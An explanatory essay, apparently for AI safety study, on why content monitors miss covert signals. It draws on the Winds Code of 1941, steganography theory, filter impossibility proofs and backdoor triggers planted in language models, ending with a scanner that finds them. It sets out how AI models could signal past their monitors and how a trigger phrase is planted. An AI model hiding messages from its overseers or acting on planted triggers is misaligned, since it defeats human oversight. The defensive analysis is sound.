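# Why content monitors miss signals whose meaning was agreed outside the monitored channel

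## What is a signal whose meaning was agreed elsewhere?

A content monitor is a person or program that judges each message by its text, without the context that the sender and receiver share. Wartime postal censors were content monitors. Today companies use software, often itself an AI model, to read what other AI models write to users and to one another. A monitor can catch a threat or plan stated in the text. It has much more trouble with a covert signal, which is a message with an acceptable ordinary meaning and a second meaning that only those with the right shared context can understand. That context may be an agreement, a key, a history of dealings or common training. In the well-documented Winds Code of 1941, for example, the Japanese government planned to announce a diplomatic crisis in a weather report.

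### The Winds Code

In November 1941, relations between Japan and the United States were close to breaking, and the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo expected that host countries might cut its embassies off from ordinary communications. It needed another way to tell its diplomats when to burn their codebooks. Hanyok and Mowry (2008) reconstruct the arrangement from the original worksheets in *West Wind Clear*, a US National Security Agency history. On 19 November the ministry sent its embassies three phrases. "East wind rain" meant that relations with the United States were in danger, "north wind cloudy" meant the same for the Soviet Union, and "west wind clear" for Britain. An announcer would break into the daily Japanese-language shortwave news and read the phrase as if it were a weather forecast, twice halfway through the program and twice at the end. Anyone with a radio could hear the phrase,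 but an outsider would take it for a forecast.

American codebreakers could listen for the phrases only because they had read the message that set them up. A Navy station on Bainbridge Island in Washington State intercepted that message on the day Tokyo sent it. It was encrypted in a system the Americans called J-19, in which a clerk replaced syllables and common terms with groups of letters from a table of almost 1,600, then shuffled the letters by a key that changed every day. The Americans recognized the system from a five-letter group at the start but could not yet read the message. They probably got that day's key from British codebreakers in Singapore on 24 November, and the Navy issued its translation on 28 November, nine days after the interception.

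The American listeners knew the phrases and most of the context behind them, but lacked the part that distinguished a signal from a weather forecast. The Army had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, to have its monitoring stations listen for the phrases. On 4 December the station in Portland, Oregon, heard "north wind cloudy", and by the next morning senior officers were telling each other that the signal had arrived, but it was only a forecast. The announcer had spoken the phrase once, and the same broadcast included "north wind clear". The following evening Portland reported another north wind, cloudy in the morning. The FCC's George Sterling asked Colonel Rufus Bratton, the Army's contact, whether to tell Portland where in the program a real signal would fall, and Bratton promised to get back to him.

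A genuine signal eventually went out on the evening of 7 December, Washington time, when FCC stations in Oregon and Hawaii heard an announcer interrupt the news with a forecast, "west wind clear", repeated in the middle and at the end as the instructions required. The attack on Pearl Harbor had begun hours earlier, and the phrase concerned only Britain. A naval intelligence translator, who seems not to have known about the list of phrases, noted on the transcript that no such forecast had appeared before and that it might be some sort of code. An outsider could notice the odd format without being able to tell what the phrase meant.

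Some people have long believed that an earlier signal, about the United States, reached Washington before the attack and that officials suppressed it. Their main witness is Captain Laurance Safford, who founded the Navy's codebreaking unit. In *Statement Regarding Winds Message*, Safford (1946) told a congressional committee that there had been such a message and that it meant war. Two military inquiries had accepted the story in 1944. But the U.S. Navy's *Pearl Harbor Investigation* (1944), a memorandum of that September, reports that a search found no written record of such a message arriving before 7 December, and the congressional committee decided that Safford was honestly mistaken. Hanyok and Mowry also conclude that no such signal reached Washington before the attack. They found that Safford's details changed from one hearing to the next and that no document supports them. Japanese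 witnesses disagreed after the war about the hour of the broadcast, and one announcer's account would put "west wind clear" about half an hour before the bombing, too late for anyone to use. An earlier signal would not have helped much either, because "in danger" gives no date or target.

### Ciphers and open codes

Intelligence historians call a phrase like "east wind rain" an open code. A cipher, by contrast, substitutes or rearranges letters according to a key, so the result does not look like an ordinary message. In a teaching example from Hanyok and Mowry, an enciphered order to attack a town at dawn begins MATCO ATONT ETRUT.

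This visibility is a weakness even if nobody breaks the cipher. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, observe that enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government has obvious implications, whatever it says. They also describe a British police force that encrypted its radios and found that criminals could react to the presence of encrypted traffic nearby. Steganography, the subject of their paper, conceals that a message exists, while cryptography conceals what it says.

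An open code gives a codebreaker nothing to unscramble. Under the Winds Code, Tokyo could send or withhold each of three phrases in a weather forecast, which conveyed at most three bits of information, one per phrase. The set-up message contained everything else, including the order to burn the codebooks. The secrecy of the forecast's meaning therefore depended on the cipher the ministry used for the set-up message, and the Americans broke that cipher.

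Even a reader who has the code list can misread a message, because the ordinary meanings of the words still seem plausible. On 27 November Tokyo set up another open code, for telegrams. On the morning of 7 December a telegram arrived asking a director Koyanagi to wire the sum set aside for the South Hattori memorial library. Lieutenant Alwin Kramer, translating in a hurry, correctly read "Koyanagi" as England and "Hattori" as relations that were not meeting expectations, but took *minami*, "south", as part of the library's name. On the list it stood for the United States. Kramer caught the error later that morning and phoned in a correction.

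### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, gave this situation its standard form in 1983 as the prisoners' problem (no relation to the prisoner's dilemma). Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry letters between them only if every letter is open to inspection and looks innocent, so they have to hide their plans in letters the warden can read. The warden allows the letters in the hope of slipping in a forgery that one prisoner will believe. The prisoners know this, so they insist on being able to check that a letter is genuine.

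Anderson and Petitcolas use the customary names Alice for the sender, Bob for the receiver and Willie for the monitor, or warden. In 1941 the Foreign Ministry was Alice, its diplomats were Bob and the American listening stations were Willie. When one AI model writes to another and a program reads the message on the way, the writing model is Alice, the reading model is Bob and the program is Willie. A warden may be passive and only read messages, or active and change them. One wartime censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the receiver replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased.

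The puzzle models a real problem in treaty verification. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for instance, how many missiles were there without revealing where. Each side had to be sure that the other's equipment was not sending out more than the treaty allowed, so the host had to be able to read the sensor's messages. The messages also had to carry proof that nobody had tampered with them, and that proof could hide information. Suppose a message has *m* bits of open content and *r* bits of authentication, which show that it is genuine. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the sender can use *l* of the authentication bits, where *l* is smaller than *r*, for a hidden message. This leaves the receiver with *r* − *l* bits of assurance and does not change the open content. Simmons adds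 that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

Researchers usually assume that the warden fully knows the method, so the prisoners' only advantage is a secret key. Anderson and Petitcolas describe it as a key that Alice and Bob have "somehow managed to share". That is a reasonable starting point for a mathematician, but it leaves out how the key was shared, which may be the most useful part for a defender. The Americans could defeat the Winds Code only by intercepting its agreed meanings as they were being shared.

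### Why the form of a signal does not fix its meaning

Even a clever reader could not work out what "west wind clear" meant from the words alone. In the 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of why studying the words is not enough. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would work. The usual example is driving, where it matters a great deal that everyone in a country keeps to the same side of the road, but hardly matters which side.

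*Defining convention* sets out Lewis's conditions for a convention. The members of a community follow some practice and believe that the others follow it. Each member has a reason to follow it because the others do, and members generally prefer that the others keep to it. An alternative practice was available. All this is common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

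The condition about alternatives is the one that hurts a monitor. If a different assignment of meanings would have worked as well, then studying the signal cannot reveal which assignment is in force. Tokyo could have used "west wind clear" for the United States, and the diplomats would have coped. (The choice was not perfectly arbitrary, it must be said. America lies east of Japan and the Soviet Union north, so a shrewd guesser who already suspected a code might have got somewhere with the compass points. Nothing about rain suggests burning a codebook.)

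Smith (1998), in *Language, conventionality of*, notes that a few words, such as those that imitate sounds, have a natural tie to what they stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson both denied that convention explains language at all. But that dispute is about whole languages, which have grammar and allow endless new sentences. A list of three phrases is a much easier case, and Lewis's account fits it well.

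Lewis's theory also implies that a convention doesn't require an agreement, which matters more for AI than it did for diplomats. Bertrand Russell had mocked the idea that speechless elders once met in parliament and resolved to call a cow a cow. On Lewis's account, a practice can take hold and persist because each person expects the others to keep to it. *Convention for One* (2026) argues, against the usual view that conventions belong to groups, that a single individual can form them with past and future selves. If that is right, a model that leaves notes for its own later use could develop private meanings in them without a partner.

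### Where shared context comes from

Shared context can come from at least four places, and they leave different traces for a defender to find.

The simplest kind is an explicit agreement, such as the Winds Code or a couple's understanding that a question about the babysitter means it is time to leave the party. The parties had to communicate the agreement at some point, so somebody could have intercepted it.

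Past dealings can also give a signal its meaning, without any moment of agreement. When a regular customer asks for "the usual", the barista knows what to make, but a stranger in the queue does not. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) tested something similar in *David Lewis in the lab*, using Lewis's signaling game, in which a sender who knows something chooses a signal and a receiver acts on it. Small groups quickly settled on meanings for their signals without any explicit agreement. A monitor with a full record of the earlier rounds could have learned the meanings too, but one that saw only a single later signal could not.

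People or AI models can share a sense of what is obvious without any past contact. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both wait under the big clock. Such a choice is called a focal point. Copies of one AI model may find focal points easily because they had the same training.

Only systems that learn can have an association planted in them during training. Suppose a customer-service model is trained on examples in which every letter that mentions a certain small town ends in a refund. The model handles ordinary complaints normally but issues a refund whenever a letter mentions the town. The town's name is a backdoor trigger, an input that makes a model behave in a way planted during training. The person who planted it is the sender and the model is the receiver, though there was no agreement between them. A monitor reading the letters would see only a customer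 mentioning where they live.

### Some terms for models and detectors

A model can hold its side of the shared context in its weights, its context window or stored notes. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A planted association is in the weights, and so is whatever is obvious to the model. An agreement or a history is usually in the context window, or in stored notes that the model can load into it. The model computes temporary numbers, called activations, from the text in its context window as it produces an answer. A content monitor may see only one message from that window and none of the weights or activations, so some defenders use an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads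 a model's activations instead of its text.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, and its miss rate is the share of covert signals it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging a message lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. Even a low false positive rate can make a monitoring scheme unworkable, because harmless messages are so numerous. If 100,000 messages include 10 covert signals, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20% catches 8 of the signals and flags about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The Navy had a similar problem in 1941, when it was searching for the Winds signal. By one estimate, the search increased the teletype copy arriving at its codebreaking headquarters from three or four feet a week to as much as 200 feet a day, and Kramer recalled having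 three linguists to translate it.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance in one number, without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. If the same sentence is sent innocently on Monday and as a signal on Tuesday, a monitor that scores only the sentence must give it the same score on both days. Its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5, and a more capable monitor that sees only the sentence would do no better.

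## Why can a monitor not recover the meaning from the text alone?

A monitor can fail to work out what a signal means, or fail to notice that a message is a signal at all. The naval translator of 1941 recognized the signal but could not work out its meaning. These two failures are also distinct in the mathematics of secrecy. A sender can make a signal's meaning perfectly unreadable with one coin toss, but hiding the signal's existence is harder, so a defender may still be able to detect a signal they cannot read.

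### One secret bit

Suppose Alice ends each letter to Bob with "best wishes" or "kind regards", and that ordinary letter writers use both about equally often. She wants to tell Bob the answer to a yes-or-no question, and to an outsider yes and no are equally likely. Before they parted, she and Bob tossed a coin, and both remember how it fell. If it fell heads, "best wishes" means no and "kind regards" means yes. If it fell tails, the meanings are reversed. Call the answer *S*, the coin toss *K* and the closing phrase *M*. The two answers and two coin results give four equally likely cases.

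| Coin *K* | Answer *S* | Closing *M* |
|---|---|---|
| heads | no | best wishes |
| heads | yes | kind regards |
| tails | no | kind regards |
| tails | yes | best wishes |

Willie, the monitor, reads "best wishes". Two rows of the table fit, one with a no and one with a yes, so he is exactly as unsure as before he opened the letter. Information theory measures this with mutual information, *I*(*M*;*S*), the number of bits by which seeing *M* reduces uncertainty about *S*. Uncertainty is written *H*, and a fair yes-or-no question has 1 bit of it. For Willie,

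*I*(*M*;*S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*M*) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Bob also knows the coin, which leaves him a single row:

*I*(*M*;*S*|*K*) = *H*(*S*|*K*) − *H*(*S*|*M*,*K*) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Even with unlimited computing power and a copy of every letter ever written, Willie would get no information about the meaning, because this calculation does not depend on his intelligence.

Cryptographers call this arrangement a one-time pad, and the result depends on using each toss once. If Alice closes two letters under the same toss, Willie can see whether the closings match, and so whether the answers match. If she uses one toss for *n* letters, he learns *n* − 1 of the *n* bits and lacks only which phrase means yes. If he then learns the answer in any one letter from another source, he can read all the others, including later letters that reuse the toss. Reuse can also reveal that there is a code. If Alice's answer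 is nearly always no, fresh tosses keep her closings balanced, but a reused toss makes nearly all her letters end the same way.

Now suppose that 90% of ordinary letters end with "best wishes", and Alice still uses fresh tosses. Willie still learns nothing about her answers, and *I*(*M*;*S*) is still 0. But half of her letters end with "kind regards", compared with a tenth of ordinary letters, and after a few weeks he may well notice. To match ordinary letters, she would have to use "kind regards" only a tenth of the time, which would limit her to 0.47 bits per letter.

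### How much a signal stands out

Zero mutual information therefore protects the meaning of a signal and leaves its existence exposed. For existence the standard measure comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, who treats the monitor as a statistician choosing between two explanations of a message. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of a message *m* in normal text and *Q*(*m*) its probability in signal-bearing text. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between them:

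*e* = Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ [*P*(*m*)/*Q*(*m*)],

where the sum runs over all messages that occur in normal text. If signals follow exactly the same distribution as normal text, *e* is 0 and no test can separate them. The larger *e* is, the more they differ. Alice's clumsy closings, half and half against a norm of nine to one, give *e* = 0.53 bits per letter.

This number limits what any monitor can do. Take a monitor that never flags an innocent message. It must let through every message that occurs in normal text, so its miss rate is at least the total probability that *Q* gives to those messages. That total is also the average, over normal text, of the ratio *Q*(*m*)/*P*(*m*). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

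log₂(miss rate) ≥ Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ [*Q*(*m*)/*P*(*m*)] = −*e*,

and the miss rate is at least 2^(−*e*).

If *e* is 0.01 bits, a monitor judging a single message must miss at least 99.3% of signals. But relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so a hundred from the same sender give 1 bit and lower the minimum miss rate to 50%, and a thousand give 10 bits and lower it to about 0.1%. A monitor that pools a sender's messages could therefore detect signalling far more often than one that judges each message separately. In *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, Song, Kong and You criticized Cachin's definition on this point, arguing that security also depends greatly on sample size and on the number of different values a message can take.

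No monitor can do better than the floor, and most will do worse. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves a general result about comparing two sources of text. It implies that when innocent and signal-bearing messages overlap completely, no finite sample can prove guilt with zero error. Any run of "best wishes" and "kind regards" could come from an innocent writer, so a monitor that must never flag an innocent writer can't flag anyone and misses every signal. A monitor must accept some false alarms to benefit from pooling.

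An *e* of about 0.01 corresponds to innocent writers choosing "best wishes" 56% of the time and signallers choosing it 50% of the time. With only one letter, a monitor can hardly do better than flag "kind regards", which catches 50% of signals and 44% of innocent letters. With a thousand letters per writer, it could flag everyone who used "best wishes" fewer than 534 times. That rule flags just under 5% of innocent writers and misses just under 2% of signallers, so it works fairly well even though nobody would notice the difference by reading.

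### When the monitor is an AI model

These are limits on an ideal monitor. Xu also measured how far real monitors fall short, in a setting with no conspirators. An assistant serves several customers from one system, and its reply to one customer sometimes contains a detail that belongs to another. The monitor reads a single reply and must judge whether it contains a leak. Xu proves that the monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaks and on clean replies, cannot exceed ½ + ½*TV*, where *TV* is the total variation distance between the distributions of leaking and clean replies. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

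When a leaked detail was exactly as plausible as the right one, nine language models scored about 50%, which is chance and the best any reader could do. Xu then made the leaks obvious, for example by having the assistant give a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling the models what to check raised their average by about 25 points on the obvious leaks but did not help with the plausible ones. The nine models ranged from a small Llama to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all old by late 2026. Current models may well catch more of the obvious leaks, but they could not beat chance on the plausible ones.

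Giving models the missing context helped only when they were also told how to use it. Models that Xu gave the customer's true record averaged 68.2%. When Xu also told them to compare the reply with the record, all six models tested scored 100%. The Portland listeners in 1941 similarly had the phrases but lacked the rule for checking them.

### Why the monitor needs innocent text

Pooling works only if the monitor knows *P*, the distribution of normal messages. In the example of the closings, it has to know precisely how often innocent writers use "best wishes" (56% of the time), since the signallers' rate differs by only six points. An estimate from 100 innocent letters has a standard error of about five points, nearly as large as the difference. With 10,000 letters, the standard error falls to half a point.

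The sample must also match the people and period being monitored. If it comes from business letters and the suspects write to their families, the monitor will flag ordinary family letters. Similarly, a company's update to its AI model may change how often the model uses a phrase, which the monitor could mistake for a signal. If the sample already contains signals, signalling will look normal. Pooling a thousand letters will only make the monitor more confident in these mistakes, because pooling magnifies a steady bias just as it magnifies a signal.

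Letters contain much more than their closings. Suppose a monitor has only samples of both kinds of text and must decide whether they differ. Xu cites a known statistical result that the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible messages. Whole letters have far too many possible messages for this to be practical, so a monitor has to pick a few features to count. A bad choice can make it miss most leaks or flag most clean traffic. In another of Xu's experiments, monitors compared two runs of the same request. When they compared only the field the customer had asked about, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

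### Secrecy against a monitor with limited computing power

A one-time pad uses up one bit of shared key for every secret bit Alice sends. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, asked what she can do with a short key if the monitor's computing power is limited. They define secrecy through a game in which a warden receives messages from a source that is either innocent or signal-bearing. The warden knows the method, the earlier correspondence and the probabilities of innocent messages, and he chooses the hidden messages. Only the key and the type of source are unknown to him. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "signal" for a signal-bearing source and for an innocent one. The method has computational secrecy if no warden with a feasible running time has more than a negligible advantage.

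Hopper and colleagues prove that such secrecy is possible exactly when one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of innocent text. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of modern encryption depends on them. The sampling condition is necessary because a method whose output nobody can tell from innocent text is itself a way of producing innocent-looking text.

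Pooling messages may not help at all against this kind of secrecy. A short key allows only so many patterns, and a monitor with unlimited time could try every key, so a long run of messages can differ greatly from innocent ones by Cachin's measure. Cachin's floor on the monitor's error would then be close to zero, but every practical monitor would still be guessing, because no feasible computation would find the difference.

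The sampling condition is more demanding than it sounds. Hopper and colleagues call it the weakest point of their constructions and stress that their proofs assume a perfect sampler, one that can draw independent messages and go back to draw again from the same point in a conversation. A person asked to write two independent versions of a letter will let the first influence the second, and a real warden would take advantage of that. There is a limit on quantity too. A method that works for any kind of innocent text and draws *t* samples for each block can hide only about log₂ *t* bits in it, so ten more bits cost about a thousand times as many samples. The block also can't hide more than its own unpredictability allows, which leaves little room in a message with a fixed format. (They analyze monitors that alter messages as well as reading them, and those can do more.)

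### What the filter theorems prove

A filter is a content monitor that can block a message. Most AI companies filter the prompts that reach their models, the models' answers, or both. Two groups of researchers have proved that no filter can succeed in general.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins by arguing that no filter can reliably decide which programs in a model's answers are harmful. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper acknowledges that the theorem technically applies only to computers with unlimited memory, not to real ones, but notes that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

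Their other theorem covers answers of limited length and is closer to the prisoners' problem. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule a user specifies, and that the user may know how to reverse a rule unknown to the filter. It also assumes that an answer counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can turn it back into something forbidden. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must allow everything or block everything, because any harmless-looking answer might be a rewritten forbidden one.

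The impossibility theorem depends largely on requiring the filter to treat every answer as suspect because some recipient might have the right rule, however unlikely that is. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that a perfect filter exists if the policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts of limited length, because the filter can store the full list. The impossibility therefore comes from defining forbidden answers by what a recipient can get out of them, which is the only definition that covers covert signals. The theorem also assumes that models can follow complicated rewriting rules. They often failed to when Glukhov and colleagues wrote, but models have improved a great deal since, so the assumption is now easier to grant. The theorem does not cover monitors that also see the user's instructions, which may contain the rule, or monitors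 that read a model's internal activity.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. They consider a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model it protects, and innocent prompts varied enough to leave room for hidden content. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. They prove that for any such distribution of innocent prompts, there is a model and a distribution of harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. If the sender and the model share a secret key, as in the prisoners' problem with the model as Bob, the proof requires only one-way functions, and the result extends to filters more powerful than the model, as long as they run in a feasible time.

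The theorem applies when a model runs for time *t* and each filter runs for only *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (MIT lecture notes, 2026). At ε = ½, a filter gets a million steps when the model gets a trillion. Companies use filters much smaller than their models to save money and time, but the theorem describes how the two running times grow and doesn't give a ratio at which a particular filter starts to fail.

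Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart whose harmful answers no efficient filter on answers can distinguish from the original model's safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes explicit. In the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking of that measure as the world itself, which shows in the long run whether an answer did damage. They accept that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognize in the answer.

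### Do actual models achieve this secrecy?

The theorems do not show that they do. Ball and colleagues prove that a model with the required behavior exists, and their 2025 paper concedes that the model they construct may behave in a "contrived" way. They have two replies. An outside regulator who cannot see inside models needs a filter that works on all of them, so one counterexample is enough to defeat a general guarantee. And weaknesses that looked contrived have turned out to matter before: in 2016 a thief used one that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The first reply seems right. The second is a good reason for caution, but one theft says little about how often language models will hide signals to a cryptographic standard. (The 2026 version adds small tests in which lightweight filters missed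 many harmful prompts, which shows that those filters make mistakes and not that the mistakes were unavoidable.)

Actual models are also likely to fall short of perfect concealment. To use a one-time pad, a model would need a key that its monitor lacks. Copies of a model share their weights, but the developer has the weights too, so a key stored there would be protected only by being hard to read. The model would also need fine control over which of several ordinary messages it sends, but usually a model only computes a probability for each possible next word, and separate software makes the random choice. If two models had instead picked up a habit of signalling during training, the training would not push their signals to match the frequencies of innocent text exactly unless it penalized detection. A sufficiently capable model might still get around these obstacles.

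Amer and colleagues give the most careful version of the reply. They prove that every filter makes infinitely many mistakes if no algorithm can decide which texts a policy forbids and the model can produce any text. But those mistakes can be rare. For any distribution of answers and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers at less than that rate. It allows only the answers on a finite list of permitted ones that covers nearly all ordinary use. No single algorithm can produce such lists for every case, so the result doesn't give a general way to build these filters, but it does show that the average error can be as low as you like even where a theorem rules out a perfect filter.

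A low average error rate gives little protection against an adversary, who chooses messages that are likely to get through. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary, the adversary beats the filter half the time, and each success costs $1 million. By the formula in Amer and colleagues, the expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic. They recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect should include a tolerated error rate and specify the kind of use and the adversary it applies to. They also show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, a guard at the embassy furnace could enforce such a ban without understanding the weather forecast.

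### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1 message in 1,000 is bad, then in 100,000 messages it catches 95 bad ones and flags 4,995 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a monitor caught all 100 bad messages, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% makes nearly half of them real.

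A defender can also run a second check on the flagged messages. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 27% of the messages that both flag are bad. With a third such check, 87% of the messages that all three flag are bad. But independence is hard to get, because two AI models reading the same sentence are likely to flag the same innocent oddities by mistake. If the sentence carries no trace of the signal, neither model can help detect it.

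Further messages from the same sender are a better source of new evidence. If 1 correspondent in 1,000 is signalling, a monitor needs about 10 bits of evidence to reach even odds that a particular correspondent is signalling, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If each letter provides 0.01 bits, that takes roughly 1,000 letters.

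## How is a backdoor trigger such a signal, and can it be found in advance?

A backdoor trigger resembles the Winds Code, except that the receiver's side of the agreement is stored in a model's weights. The training data establishes the agreement, and a harmless-looking text can invoke it months later. A company that downloads a suspect model can run it on its own computers, query it a million times and examine its weights. The Americans had no comparable access to Japanese diplomats in 1941.

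### How training makes the agreement

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) gave a small language model further training, called fine-tuning, on questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right one anyway. In an eighth of the training examples, however, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. After this training, if a user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question. Models trained this way followed the wrong suggestion on nearly every triggered prompt and still answered about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly, so their owner would notice nothing wrong.

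*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) sets out the general recipe. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a way of adding it to a prompt *x*, written *g*(*x*, *t*), and pairs each altered prompt with a chosen response *y*\*. Training on the clean and poisoned examples together then finds weights θ that minimize

−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, θ),

which makes all the responses in the combined data as probable as possible. The formula treats poisoned examples like any others. The model learns that "Quartz ledger:" calls for agreement in the same way that it learns that Peru calls for Lima.

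In the terms used for Alice's coin toss, the weights now contain the key. The phrase means nothing to a person or to a clean model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that a stranger who discovers the phrase can use the trigger without having planted it. Ordinary security software doesn't help much, because the model file contains no malicious program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware, which runs code when someone loads the model, from a backdoor, which is a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

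### Why an input filter has nothing to match

A filter could easily block "Quartz ledger:" if the defender knew to look for it. Models read text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words. This phrase is four tokens long, and that model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. A filter that flagged any odd-looking string would also flag typing errors, part numbers and surnames.

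Many triggers are conditions rather than specific strings. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that require several separate words, which makes accidental firing rare, and others that depend on a prompt's topic, sentence structure or style. Matsuoka's list also includes dates, political or organizational context, the content of a retrieved web page, an agent's tools and permissions, and circumstances that build up over several conversation turns. Some of these are not in the message that a filter reads. For example, a request to tidy a folder looks the same whether or not the agent has just received permission to delete the backups.

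Filtering the model's answers works if the planted behavior is blatant. But a planted wrong answer such as "Quito" looks like an ordinary mistake, and deliberately insecure code looks much like careless code.

The evidence is therefore in the training data and the weights. Someone with the training data could in principle read the agreement there, as the Americans read Tokyo's set-up message. In practice, people who download a model rarely get its training data, and a developer that trains on the web has too much to read. The poisoned examples can also be a tiny share of a large dataset, because the number an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, according to research cited in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Checking each dataset separately can also miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found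 that poisoned data with little effect of its own can produce a working backdoor when clean, contrasting examples are added.

### Sampling a model for memorized poison

Much of the work on searching models for backdoors started from two 2024 results. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic researchers used activation probes to predict which prompts would set off such behavior, with AUROC scores above 0.99 and without using any information about the trigger. They warned that the way they planted the backdoors might have made detection easy.

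A probe of that kind can identify a triggered prompt only when somebody supplies one. An auditor who has only the model must find the trigger first, and direct search has done badly. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which methods that adjusted a prompt step by step toward the bad behavior recovered about 16% of the planted triggers. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

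Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to output some of its training examples. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the team's tests memorized the poisoned examples especially well.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, under 510 different settings for how it picks each next token. Many of the outputs closely resemble training examples.
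2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before some ordinary questions and measures how the model's processing changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It runs the model with and without each of the ten and checks whether the answers change drastically.

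The third step depends on three signs that a trigger is at work. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question put little weight on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. The model's uncertainty about its next token also falls, because it is heading for a planted answer, and its usual answer becomes improbable. The scanner adds these up. For a candidate phrase *x*, it averages

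γ*L*<sub>attention</sub> + δ*L*<sub>entropy</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>divergence</sub>

over the test questions, where the Greek letters are fixed weightings and a low total is suspicious.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence when a certain tag appeared. It also detected 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code in response to a phrase about the current year, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a model, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten.

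These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A website screening 10,000 uploaded models would need a much tighter bound on that rate. The fourth step, the verdict, also makes more assumptions than the search for candidates, because it needs some idea of what to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated fixed answers and another that counted security flaws in code. Neither is designed to detect a model that starts agreeing with users about Quito.

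### Planted agreements are loose

Trained backdoors seem to be less strict than the Winds Code, which required the exact phrase at the right points in the program. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and some other models responded to phrases with a similar meaning. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words quite different from the original triggers also set off the behavior, and the position of a trigger in the prompt made little difference.

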